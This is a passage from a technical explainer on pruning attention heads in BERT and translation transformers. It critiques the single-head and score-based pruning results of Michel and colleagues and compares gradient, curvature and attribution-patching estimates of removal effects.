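If most heads can be removed individually, a layer may need only one. Michel and colleagues tested this by closing the gates on all but one head in a single layer, leaving the other layers intact. They tried keeping each head in turn and reported the best result.

One reviewer of the paper objected to this "soundbite" result because Michel and colleagues had picked the best head using the test set. With 16 heads to choose from, the best head's score is probably partly luck. In a reply published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, Michel and colleagues described a fairer check in which they picked the best head on the 2013 news data and measured BLEU on the 2014 data. The table gives the change in BLEU for each layer of the translation model. The number before the slash uses the 2013 data for both steps, and the number after it comes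 from the fairer check.

| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Encoder-decoder attention | Decoder self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 / −1.96 | +0.24 / +0.02 | −0.03 / +0.03 |
| 2 | −0.16 / −0.57 | +0.06 / +0.09 | +0.12 / −0.13 |
| 3 | +0.12 / −0.45 | +0.05 / −0.42 | +0.18 / 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.15 / −0.30 | −0.24 / −0.60 | +0.17 / −0.31 |
| 5 | +0.02 / −0.32 | −1.55 / −2.75 | −0.04 / −0.66 |
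| 6 | −0.36 / −0.67 | −13.56 / −18.89 | +0.24 / −0.03 |

In the original test, keeping only one head changed the score by at most 0.24 points in 14 of the 18 layers. In the fairer check, that was true of only 6 layers, and the median went from roughly no change to a loss of 0.37 points. The loss was statistically significant in about half of the layers. The reviewer was therefore right that the original numbers were too favourable, although most layers still lost less than a point. The largest exception in both tests was the last encoder-decoder layer, where keeping one head lowered the score by at least 13.56 points, more than a third of the model's total.

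The tables don't include results for a layer with all its gates closed, so when a layer does well with one head, they don't show whether the model needed even that head.

BERT's layers did better than the translation model's. The largest loss was 0.96 percentage points, in layer 9, and layers 2, 7 and 10 improved slightly. None of the changes was statistically significant. Choosing the heads on 5,000 training examples instead of the test data gave the same result in nine of the twelve layers and changed the other three by at most 0.12 points. Choosing heads on the test data was therefore much less of a problem for BERT than for the translation model.

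### A change that is not significant

A test that finds no significant change may be too weak to detect one. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, estimated the statistical power of common language-processing experiments, meaning the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For the MultiNLI matched test set, they estimated an 80% chance of detecting a 0.67-point improvement over a leading system of the time. BERT lost 0.72 points when layer 8 kept only one head and 0.96 points when layer 9 did, yet neither loss counted as significant.

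The reason may be the choice of test. Card and colleagues assume the usual threshold of 0.05 and a paired test, which compares two models' answers on each example. Michel and colleagues used a t-test with a threshold of 0.01 and don't say whether it was paired. The matched validation set has 9,815 sentence pairs, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MultiNLI)*, so the 0.96-point loss amounts to about 94 extra mistakes. If the t-test treated the two sets of answers as independent samples, a loss would have had to reach about 1.35 points to be significant at BERT's accuracy of roughly 84%. In a paired test, the 0.96-point loss would not have been significant only if exactly one of the full and reduced models was right on more than about 1,330 pairs, which seems like a lot for a change to one layer. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence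 that layer 9 needs only one head.

The translation tests seem more sensitive. Card and colleagues estimate that a typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives only a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point, but they compared separately built translation systems, which differ on most sentences. Removing one head from a model probably leaves many translations unchanged, so a paired test has much less noise. Michel and colleagues used a paired test, in which changes as small as 0.15 points were significant. Even so, losses too small for any of these tests to detect could add up when many heads are removed.

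### Pruning the whole model by score

To measure the cumulative effect of removing heads, Michel and colleagues removed them from across the whole model, from lowest to highest importance score, without retraining. The translation model could lose up to 20% of its heads and BERT up to 40% with no noticeable loss in performance. BERT has half as many heads, so both figures come to about 58 heads. Performance fell sharply when more heads were removed.

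The same reviewer found these numbers much less surprising than the single-head result. In response, the researchers added three more tasks for BERT: judging whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC). BERT could lose up to 60% of its heads on SST-2 and 50% on the other two without a noticeable effect.

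It isn't clear that BERT has more spare heads on these tasks. "Noticeable" is a judgement based on a plotted curve, not a statistical test, and small losses are harder to see on small data sets. Card and colleagues estimate that the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about one percentage point on SST-2's test set of 1,821 sentences and about 1.6 points on MRPC's 1,725 pairs. The validation sets that Michel and colleagues used for these tasks are even smaller.

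*Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* includes a rerun of score-based pruning on BERT, with exact accuracies on MultiNLI's mismatched validation set:

| Heads left (of 144) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 132 | 84.4% |
| 108 | 84.2% |
| 96 | 84.2% |
| 84 | 83.5% |
| 72 | 82.5% |
| 60 | 81.7% |
| 48 | 79.3% |
| 36 | 70.8% |
| 24 | 47.5% |
| 12 | 40.6% |

This supports the 40% figure fairly well. With 84 heads left, or 42% removed, accuracy is 0.9 points lower than with 132 heads, a difference that is easy to overlook on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%. BERT's accuracy collapses later, falling about 32 points between 48 and 24 heads. Random guessing among the three answers would get about 33%.

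The 20% figure for translation looks less reliable. The same rerun used a small German-to-English model with 72 heads. BLEU was 32.9 with 68 heads left, 29.1 with 64 and only 11.2 with 60, so removing a sixth of the heads made the model nearly useless. The small model that Michel and colleagues had trained on the same German-English data kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU with up to 40% of its heads removed.

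The two small models had different numbers of heads, and the two versions of the score may also have differed. The formula in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* doesn't include normalisation by layer, so its ranking may have stripped a layer that the model can't do without. The ranking removed the wrong 12 heads, since that paper's small model still scored 32.2 with a different set of 60, chosen with learned gates and without changing the trained weights. How many heads a model can lose therefore depends on how they are chosen as well as on the model, and the 20% in the 2019 paper is best read as a result for one model and one version of the score.

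### Sixteen heads against one

*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* shows that one head is roughly enough for most layers of a trained model, as long as all the other layers keep their heads. But cutting every layer to one head would remove 94% of the translation model's heads or 92% of BERT's, and Michel and colleagues conclude that neither model would survive this without retraining or a substantial loss. Michel wrote in a later blog post about the work that "in general, multiple heads are better than one".

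BERT's scores give an idea of how badly the losses compound. If the changes from the one-layer tests were additive, cutting all twelve layers to their best head would lower the score by about 3.3 points. In the rerun, BERT scored about 44 points lower with 12 heads than with 132. The comparison is rough, because those 12 heads weren't necessarily one per layer and weren't chosen for being the best on their own. But the 40-point difference between the two drops is far too large for the choice of heads alone to explain, given that the learned gates left BERT at only 56.3% with 12 heads and the same trained weights.

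Michel and colleagues promised the reviewers they would clarify the single-head claim and put it in context. The final paper's introduction warns that most heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance, though the SST-2 result is an exception. The published abstract, however, still says that "some layers can even be reduced to a single head", without mentioning that the tests covered one layer at a time. The conference's summary of the reviews also leads with the single-head finding.

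The title also sounds like a question about how to build a transformer, which these experiments can't answer because both models were trained with all their heads and had some removed afterwards. The surviving head in a pruned translation layer has only a sixteenth of the layer's attention weights, whereas designers who choose a single head from the start normally give it the full width. Another reviewer asked for the analysis to include models trained with different numbers of heads. The reply published by NeurIPS offered more tasks and data sets, but no comparison of otherwise equal models. Vaswani and colleagues did compare models trained with different numbers of heads, and their results are better evidence on this question. Michel likewise writes in his blog post that sixteen heads are better than one during training, but that many of them turn out to be redundant afterwards.

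### The score beat the measured removal effects

Pruning heads by the gradient-based importance score gave better results than pruning them by the damage measured in the single-head experiment. That experiment had shown how much BLEU or accuracy each model lost without each head, so Michel and colleagues could also prune in order of measured damage, starting with the least harmful removals. They tried both orders on both models.

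This is surprising because the measured order had an advantage. Its removal effects came from the same data used to test the pruned models, while the translation model's importance scores came from other data. One reviewer asked why pruning by the final metric would do worse than pruning by the score, and the published reply doesn't address the question.

The two orders differ in more than the use of a derivative, so the result doesn't show that a derivative is better than an exact measurement. The importance score uses the loss, which responds to small changes in the model's probabilities. The other order uses accuracy, which changes only when an answer flips between right and wrong, so many heads have nearly the same removal effect and their order is mostly noise. The score also averages absolute values over examples, and Michel and colleagues normalised it by layer. A fair test of the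 derivative would compare it with the exact change in loss for each head, averaged and normalised in the same way.

On these two models, ranking heads by the gradient-based score took less compute than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each head, and it gave a better order for pruning. The score's success at pruning is therefore not evidence that it estimates those effects accurately.

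### Which kind of attention needs its heads

Michel and colleagues repeated the score-based pruning on each of the translation model's three types of attention separately, leaving the other two intact. With 80% of the heads removed from either encoder or decoder self-attention, the model still reached a BLEU of around 30, about 6 points below the intact model. The translations were clearly worse but still usable. Pruning more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads caused a catastrophic drop in BLEU.

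The difference makes sense because a decoder that loses access to the source sentence can still produce fluent French, but the French will have little to do with the English. Losing self-attention does less damage, since each token's own vector still passes through the layer.

Michel and colleagues conclude that encoder-decoder attention depends much more on having multiple heads than self-attention does. The one-layer tests suggest this is mainly true near the top of the decoder. Reducing any one of the first four encoder-decoder layers to a single head lost at most 0.6 points, even in the fairer check, while reducing the fifth lost up to 2.75 and the sixth up to 18.89. Pruning by a score normalised within each layer tends to take heads from all six layers, so the catastrophic drop could come largely from the last one or two.

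*Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* used learned gates instead of importance scores and found a similar pattern in its small translation model. Many more encoder-decoder heads survived than heads of the other two types, and once fewer than 16 of the 72 heads remained, none were in encoder self-attention. This agreement is useful because the two methods choose heads in quite different ways.

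### How much faster the model gets

To measure speed, Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads instead of setting their gates to 0. They ran the full and pruned models on MultiNLI examples three times on each of two machines with GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards.

| Batch size | Full model (examples per second) | Half the heads (examples per second) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0 | 17.3 | 1.9% |
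| 4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 2.7% |
| 16 | 114.0 | 134.0 | 17.5% |
| 64 | 124.7 | 146.6 | 17.5% |

At batch size 1, the gain of 0.3 examples per second is no larger than the standard deviation between runs. A likely reason is that one example doesn't use a graphics card's full capacity, so a smaller matrix multiplication saves hardly any time. The speedup therefore matters for a service that processes many texts at once, but hardly at all for one that answers a single request at a time.

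These numbers are corrected. In the submitted draft, a hardware default had made some of the runs in the speed comparison abnormally slow. Michel and colleagues credit Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, whose independent reproduction helped them find the mistake.

Removing even a large share of the heads makes a model only moderately smaller and faster, because attention makes up only part of the model. Half of BERT's heads hold about 14 million of its 110 million weights, or 13%. In *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, removing more than 90% of the heads made BERT about 33% faster and 24% smaller.

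The 17.5% speed-up also comes with a loss of accuracy. Michel and colleagues measured the speed-up with 50% of the heads removed, but on MultiNLI they could remove only up to 40% without a noticeable loss. In the later rerun, BERT was about 2 percentage points less accurate with half its heads than with 132 of them.

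## When the derivative misjudges a single head

Even when only one head is removed, the slope of the loss at an open gate can poorly predict how the loss changes when the gate closes. One reason, in a well-trained model, is saturation. The loss on many examples is already so low that its slope is close to zero, even where removing a head would raise the loss a great deal.

### A reversed ranking

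Suppose a model chooses between two answers and only one head favours the correct one. With its gate open, the head raises the correct answer's score above the other's by a margin $m$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\xi) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m\xi}\right)$$

The slope at $\xi = 1$ predicts that removal will raise the loss by $m/(1+e^{m})$. The actual rise is $\log 2 - \log(1+e^{-m})$.

Suppose head A does this job on one kind of example with $m = 5$, and head B does it on another kind with $m = 0.5$. With head A, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.993. Removing A lowers that probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.69, but the predicted rise from the slope is only 0.03. With head B, the probability is only 0.62. The predicted rise from removing B is 0.19, close to the actual rise of 0.22. Ranking by the slope therefore puts A first for removal, although removing A raises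 the loss about three times as much as removing B.

The effect of removing a head grows steadily with $m$, but the effect predicted from the slope peaks at about 0.28, near $m = 1.3$, and then falls. A head with $m = 0.07$ gets the same score as head A, although removing it would raise the loss by only 0.03.

At least in this simple model, saturation preserves the ranking of heads within a single example. If several heads add $m_1, m_2, \dots$ to a total margin $M$, the predicted effect of removing head $h$ is $m_h/(1+e^{M})$, and the factor $1/(1+e^{M})$ is the same for all of them. Averaging over examples can change the ranking, because this factor is the probability of the wrong answer, so examples that the model answers correctly with high confidence hardly count.

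A slope near zero is also ambiguous, because the slope is tiny whether head A is the only support for the answer or has a substitute. If another head adds a margin of 5 on the same examples as A, closing A's gate raises the loss by only 0.007.

### A rule and its exception

Mozer and Smolensky encountered this problem in 1988 with a network that had four binary inputs, A to D, and had to learn a rule and one exception. The output had to be on when A and B were both on (the rule), and also when all four inputs were off (the exception). During training, one hidden unit learned the rule and the other learned the exception. The network can get 15 of the 16 possible inputs right with only the rule unit, but at most 12 with only the exception unit, because no unit then detects the four inputs in which A and B are on.

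When Mozer and Smolensky computed the gate derivative from the squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, so pruning would have wrongly removed the rule unit. With the absolute error, the scores were 1.49 and 0.17. All four scores are averages over 100 training runs, with standard errors of 0.003 and 0.005 for the last two.

With target $t$ and output $o$, the derivative of $(t-o)^2$ contains the factor $t-o$. The network always learned the exception last, so the remaining error was larger there than on the other 15 inputs, and that one input dominated the average. The derivative of $|t-o|$ has no such factor, but it can still be too small because the output unit's response flattens near its limits. This may explain the large underestimate in the task where only one input mattered.

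The usual loss for language models carries the same risk. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer and $z$ is that answer's logit, meaning its score before softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

The score weights an answer with $p = 0.99$ by 0.01 and one with $p = 0.5$ by 0.5. Suppose a data set has 95 easy examples with $p = 0.99$ and 5 hard ones with $p = 0.5$, and a head shifts the margin equally on all of them. The five hard examples then supply 72% of the head's score. A head that keeps the 95 easy answers right can therefore rank below one that matters only for the five hard ones.

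BERT is more prone to this problem than the translation model. Michel and colleagues scored its heads on training data, which a fine-tuned model fits especially closely. Scoring on held-out examples should help, but a good classifier is confident on most of those too. In translation, the next word is often uncertain, so the loss stays well above zero on many tokens.

Another option is to differentiate the logits instead of the loss, since logits don't flatten as $p$ approaches 1, but this removes only part of the error. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared several output measures on feed-forward neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, a small open language model. The first-order estimate was off by 40.9% for the log-probability, 38.9% for the difference between two logits and 33.3% for a single logit, with overlapping confidence intervals. Most of the error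 in that test therefore arose before the final softmax.

### Adding the curvature

Closing a gate changes the head's output in a straight line, so any bend in the loss comes from later steps: normalisation, the attention and feed-forward parts of higher layers, and the final softmax. A second-order estimate includes this bend:

$$\Delta_h \approx -\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h^2}$$

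For head B this gives 0.218, almost exactly the true 0.219. For head A it gives 0.117 instead of 0.686, so the ranking is still wrong. At an open gate the slope and curvature are both nearly zero, and a better description of the loss at that point can't show how steep the loss becomes further away.

The second derivative is still useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and recommend treating ratios above 0.3 as suspect. Head A has a ratio of 2.5, and head B has a ratio of 0.16. In Zhang and Wang's tests on Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

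Computing the curvature takes a second backward pass, which differentiates the first derivative again. Zhang and Wang put the cost at about three times that of a plain backward pass. But one such pass for all the gates together returns, for each head, the sum of its own curvature and its interactions with every other head:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial^2 \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h\, \partial \xi_k}$$

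Computing the $k = h$ term alone requires a separate pass for each head, which uses more compute than removing the head and measuring the loss. Zhang and Wang describe reading every head's correction off a single pass, which would mix in interactions with other heads. One method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) avoids this bias by giving each component a random sign and averaging over several passes. The interactions then cancel on average, though they still add noise.

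Fisher information is a cheaper substitute for curvature. For a negative log-probability, the average curvature equals the average squared slope, provided that one draws the answers from the model's own predictions. After training, the signed first-order term also averages out close to zero, which leaves

$$\Delta_h \approx \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_x\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right)^2$$

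Kwon and colleagues (2022) used a score of this kind to prune BERT in *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers*. It takes no more computation than the importance score, because it squares the same derivatives instead of taking their absolute values. Squaring favours heads with rare but large effects. A head with a derivative of 1 on one example in ten and 0 on the rest has an importance score of 0.1 and a Fisher score of 0.05. A head with a derivative of 0.2 on every example has an importance score of 0.2 and a Fisher score of 0.02, so the two scores rank these heads in opposite orders.

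People usually compute the Fisher score with the recorded correct answers instead of answers drawn from the model. On a saturated example, Head A's true curvature is 0.166, but its squared slope for the correct answer is 0.0011, about 150 times smaller. Computed this way, the Fisher score worsens the error that saturation causes.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, uses a more general quadratic estimate that also chooses what to put in the place of the removed part. For a single unit with activation $a_s$ on example $s$, gradient $g_s$ and curvature $h_s$, replacing the activation with a constant $c$ changes the average loss by about

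$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left[g_s\,(c - a_s) + \frac{1}{2}\, h_s\,(c - a_s)^2\right]$$

Setting $c = 0$ and dropping the second term gives the signed version of the gate score. The best constant is $c^* = (\sum_s h_s a_s - \sum_s g_s)/\sum_s h_s$, provided the curvatures have a positive sum. If the curvature is the same on every example and the gradients average zero, $c^*$ is the unit's average activation. Given the gradients and curvatures, the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples and units.

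Asiaee's main experiments prune units and channels in image networks rather than attention heads, and the quadratic estimate did poorly in one of them. That experiment removed 25% to 75% of the feed-forward units in the last block of a small image transformer that had an accuracy of 84.6% before pruning. Pruning by the quadratic score with its own constants reduced accuracy to between 72% and 76% before retraining, while random removal kept it at 83% or higher. In a smaller network, Asiaee traced a similar failure to choosing each constant separately, which ignores interactions between units. A more refined estimate for each part on its own can evidently give worse results when many parts are removed together.

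Asiaee also checks whether a score depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a unit's activation by $s$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $s$ leaves the network's output unchanged. But this rescaling changed a ranking by activation variance so much that the sets of units kept before and after overlapped no more than random sets would. Rescaling a head's value and output matrices in this way doesn't change the importance score $a^\top g$, because $a$ grows by a factor of $s$ and $g$ shrinks by the same factor. The gradient norms that Guo and Sheridan use do change, because the gradient for the value matrix shrinks and nothing offsets it.

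### Averaging slopes along the way

Since saturation hides the steep part of the curve, the natural remedy is to measure the slope at several gate values. The removal effect is exactly the average of the predicted changes along the path:

$$\Delta_h = -\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\, d\xi_h \approx -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\bigg|_{\xi_h = \xi^{(k)}}$$

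This is integrated gradients applied to a gate. Zhang and Wang also propose a mixture, which divides the path into steps and uses the slope and curvature at the start of each. The table shows each method's result for the two heads in the example.

| Estimate of the removal effect | Head A ($m=5$) | Head B ($m=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the open gate | 0.033 | 0.189 |
| Slope and curvature at the open gate | 0.117 | 0.218 |
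| Slope and curvature in five steps | 0.646 | 0.219 |
| Average of five slopes | 0.676 | 0.219 |
| Exact removal | 0.686 | 0.219 |

The fourth row uses slopes at the midpoints of five equal segments of the path, at gate values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Taking them at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 instead gives only 0.46 for head A, because that puts too much weight on the saturated end.

Hao and colleagues (2020) brought this idea to attention heads with self-attention attribution. As Guo and Sheridan restate the method, it multiplies each entry of a head's table of attention weights $A_h$ by an averaged gradient:

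$$\mathrm{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \frac{1}{S}\sum_{k=1}^{S} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\frac{k}{S}A\right)}{\partial A_h}$$

Here $F$ is a number computed from the model's output, $A$ contains the attention weights of all heads in the layer, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Scaling the attention weights by 0.4 has the same effect as setting the gate to 0.4. But the formula scales all heads in the layer together, so with enough steps, the entries for the whole layer add up to the effect of closing every gate in it. A head's importance is its largest entry, averaged over examples. This shows where a head has a strong influence, but it isn't an estimate of the effect of removing that head alone.

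Averaging slopes for a single head also takes more computation than removing the head. It requires $S$ forward and backward passes, while closing the gate and measuring the loss takes one forward pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics card for each of their tasks. Removing each head in turn takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Moving all the gates together makes averaging practical, but then each head's result also depends on its interactions with the others.

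### Another input instead of zero

If pruning will replace a head's output with its average $\mu_h$ instead of zero, the matching first-order score is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left|(a - \mu_h)^\top g\right|$$

Suppose the earlier head, which always adds about 10 in some direction and varies by only 0.1, has a gradient in that direction of $+0.02$ on half of the examples and $-0.02$ on the rest. The original score is 0.2 and the centred one is at most 0.002. The head is easy to replace with a constant, but the original score doesn't show this. A centred score isn't always more informative, though. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, replacing either of two groups of heads with averages lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished the groups.

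Researchers who study how models work often replace a head's output with its output on a different prompt. For example, they may run the model on "City: Barcelona, Country:" and insert one head's output from the same prompt with Beijing. This is *activation patching*, and it takes one forward pass per component and prompt. *Attribution patching* estimates the result from a gradient:

$$\hat\Delta_h = (a' - a)^\top g$$

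Here $a'$ is the output on the other prompt. Setting $a' = 0$ gives $-a^\top g$, the first-order estimate of the removal effect. The importance score of Michel and colleagues is therefore the average absolute value of attribution patching with zero in place of the other prompt's output. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also take the absolute value on each prompt pair. In *AtP*, they trace the approximation partly to the 2017 paper by Molchanov and colleagues from which the head score descends.

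Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score all components. This matters most for very small components, which can be too numerous to patch one by one. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Kramár and colleagues use the gradient only to decide the order in which to check components exactly. Overestimating a component therefore wastes one check, but underestimating it may mean it is never checked. They found two common causes of underestimates and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

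Saturated attention causes many of the misses. When softmax puts nearly all of a head's weight on one token, a small change to the query or key hardly moves the weights, although a different query might move them completely. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights with the new query or key and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat\Delta = (\alpha' - \alpha)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha}$$

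where $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the old and new attention weights. For all queries and keys together, this costs less than two extra forward passes. It does little for the importance score, however, because a gate acts on the head's output, after its softmax. The softmaxes in later layers can still saturate, and AtP\* doesn't recompute those.

The other cause is cancellation between a head's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is $+1.00$ and the indirect effect is $-0.90$, so the true total is 0.10. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at $-0.99$, the estimated total is only 0.01. AtP\* deals with this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the results:

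$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_h^{(\ell)}\right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat\Delta_h^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. If the indirect effect in the example runs through a single later layer of a 12-layer model, the score rises from 0.01 to 0.10. But a head whose two effects actually cancel gets about 0.09, so distinguishing a missed head from a harmless one still requires an exact check. The correction also takes up to $L$ extra backward passes. Kramár and colleagues found that it helps less when they average over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. The importance score also averages over many examples, so cancellation probably affects it less.

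### How closely the estimates match exact measurement

The measured effects of removing heads are stable enough to use as a standard for comparison. Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on two separate sets of examples, and the two rankings by removal effect had a correlation of 0.974.

Zhang and Wang tested the slope directly against zeroing. They measured effects on the log-probability of the correct next token, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The table gives the median relative error of the estimates. Gemma-2-2B is an open model from Google, and the name task is the one Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

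| Model and task | Slope alone | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 13.2% | 2.2% |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 9.4% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.3% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, completing facts | 19.2% | 4.1% |

For a typical head, the slope predicts the removal effect quite well because each head contributes only a small part of a token's vector. When Zhang and Wang patched in activations from a prompt with one random token changed, the median error was 4% to 7% for heads but 33% to 35% for the inputs to feed-forward neurons. These results don't rule out serious saturation in a fine-tuned classifier such as BERT, which often assigns its answer a much higher probability than a language model assigns its predicted next word.

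Some large misses also don't show up in the median. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 had the seventh-largest effect on the name task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. Adding the curvature raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On the fact task, attribution patching found on average only 47% of the five most important heads in Gemma-2-2B and 46% in Llama-3.1-8B.

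Across all heads, the Kendall correlation between the attribution patching and exact patching rankings ranged from 0.35 to 0.72. This measure is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, so the gradient ordered about 68% to 86% of pairs correctly. Zhang and Wang call this a strong global ranking, but at the low end about a third of pairs are in the wrong order, which would be a lot for someone pruning from the bottom of the list.

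Curvature probably isn't the main reason for these low correlations. The second-order correction removed most of the median error but only changed GPT-2's correlation on the name task from 0.568 to 0.567, and nearly exact estimates should give a nearly exact ranking. On Pythia-410M's fact task, the errors for the five most important heads averaged 69% of the range of true effects, and averaging ten slopes along each head's own path only reduced this to 64%. Ten slopes should come much closer unless the loss changes very abruptly along these paths. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from a mismatch between the quantity estimated and the quantity measured, which would make the gradient look less accurate than it is.

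In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), Maka, Semerci and colleagues compared gradients at the attention weights with the effect of increasing a head's attention between chosen words, and found that the two aligned in three models. This result supports a pruning score only indirectly, because pruning removes a head rather than increasing its attention.

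If a head's estimate is wrong in the same way on every prompt, a few exact measurements can correct it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two open models from Alibaba. They measured some effects exactly on a set of calibration prompts and added each measured head's average error to its later estimates. On the fact task, this reduced the error of the heads' average effects by 75% to 79%, although the measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads. On the name task, it increased the error for Qwen2.5-7B by 52%. Where the correction helped, it took less compute than extra exact measurements only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

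For a model of BERT's size, checking the heads selected for removal is simpler. Removing 40% of the heads means removing 58, and closing their gates one at a time takes 58 forward passes per example. This would catch a saturated head like A, but it measures each head's effect only with the other 57 still in place.

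## Three meanings of a redundant head

When closing a head's gate does no harm, people often call the head redundant. The word can stand for three different claims:

- A head is redundant alone if the trained model does about as well without it while all the other heads stay.
- A set of heads is redundant together if the trained model does about as well after losing the whole set.
- Heads are redundant from the start if a model trained without them does about as well as a model trained with them.

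None of these claims implies the next. Michel and colleagues' single-head tests support only the claim about individual heads, and their pruning curves support the claim about groups of heads. Neither result shows whether the spare heads were redundant from the start.

### Two heads that do the same thing

Suppose two heads each raise the correct answer's score by 4 relative to the wrong answer's. The loss is then

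$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_1, \xi_2) = \log\left(1 + e^{-4(\xi_1 + \xi_2)}\right)$$

| Open gates | Probability of the correct answer | Loss | Score of each open head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| One | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.693 | – |

Removing either head alone raises the loss by only 0.018, so each is redundant on its own. Removing both raises it by 0.69, about 19 times the sum of the separate effects, so the pair is not redundant.

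After one head is removed, the other's importance score rises about fifty-fold, from 0.0013 to 0.072. The remaining head has the same weights and output as before, but the loss is now steeper because the answer has a smaller margin. Even the new score is far too low, because removing this head too raises the loss by another 0.675.

A second-order estimate doesn't help much here either. Computed with both gates open and including the interaction between them, it predicts that removing both heads will raise the loss by only 0.013.

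Two heads can also be redundant as a pair even if neither is redundant alone. Suppose one head adds a constant that another head subtracts, and the loss is $(\xi_1 - \xi_2)^2$. Removing either head raises the loss from 0 to 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. Someone who tested only single heads would wrongly conclude that both are necessary.

### Scores that go out of date

If we call the two identical heads A and B and add a head C whose removal always raises the loss by 0.03, the best pair to remove is C and either A or B. Removing that pair raises the loss by 0.048.

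| Ranking method | Values for A, B and C | Heads removed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance score, computed once | 0.0013, 0.0013, 0.03 | A and B | 0.69 |
| Exact removal effect, computed once | 0.018, 0.018, 0.03 | A and B | 0.69 |
| Importance score, recomputed after A is gone | B: 0.072, C: 0.03 | A and C | 0.048 |
| Exact removal effect, recomputed after A is gone | B: 0.675, C: 0.03 | A and C | 0.048 |

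Either ranking, if computed only once, gives the worst pair of heads to prune. Each value applies to a model with all its other heads intact, which is no longer the case after the first removal. Even exact measurements of single-head effects have this problem, so they can be a poor guide to pruning many heads.

Identical heads are a particularly bad case because they get identical scores and end up next to each other in the ranking, so a single cut tends to remove both. Recomputing the scores after every 10% of heads, as the Hugging Face script does, helps only if the two heads fall into different steps. For BERT, one step is about 14 heads.

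Overlap between heads distorts the rankings by importance score and by measured removal effect in the same way, so it doesn't by itself explain why the importance score did better in the 2019 experiments. But if Michel and colleagues recomputed the importance scores during pruning but didn't remeasure the removal effects, the score had an advantage unrelated to derivatives.

Recomputing the scores can also make things worse. In the example of the two heads that cancel, both scores start at 0. Removing one head raises the loss to 1 and the other head's score to 2, so that head is kept if the ranking is recomputed. Pruning by the original ranking would remove both heads and bring the loss back to 0. Recomputing should help overall if heads that overlap are more common than heads that cancel, which seems likely but is an empirical question.

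### Greedy-Gnorm and its baselines

Guo and Sheridan's Greedy-Gnorm recomputes its score after each removal, so it can separate even identical heads. They tested it on BERT and three related models. The table shows their results, with the number of removed heads calculated from the reported weight counts.

| Model and task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment of financial news | 117 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
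| ALBERT, MultiNLI | 3 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, identifying the language | 105 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |

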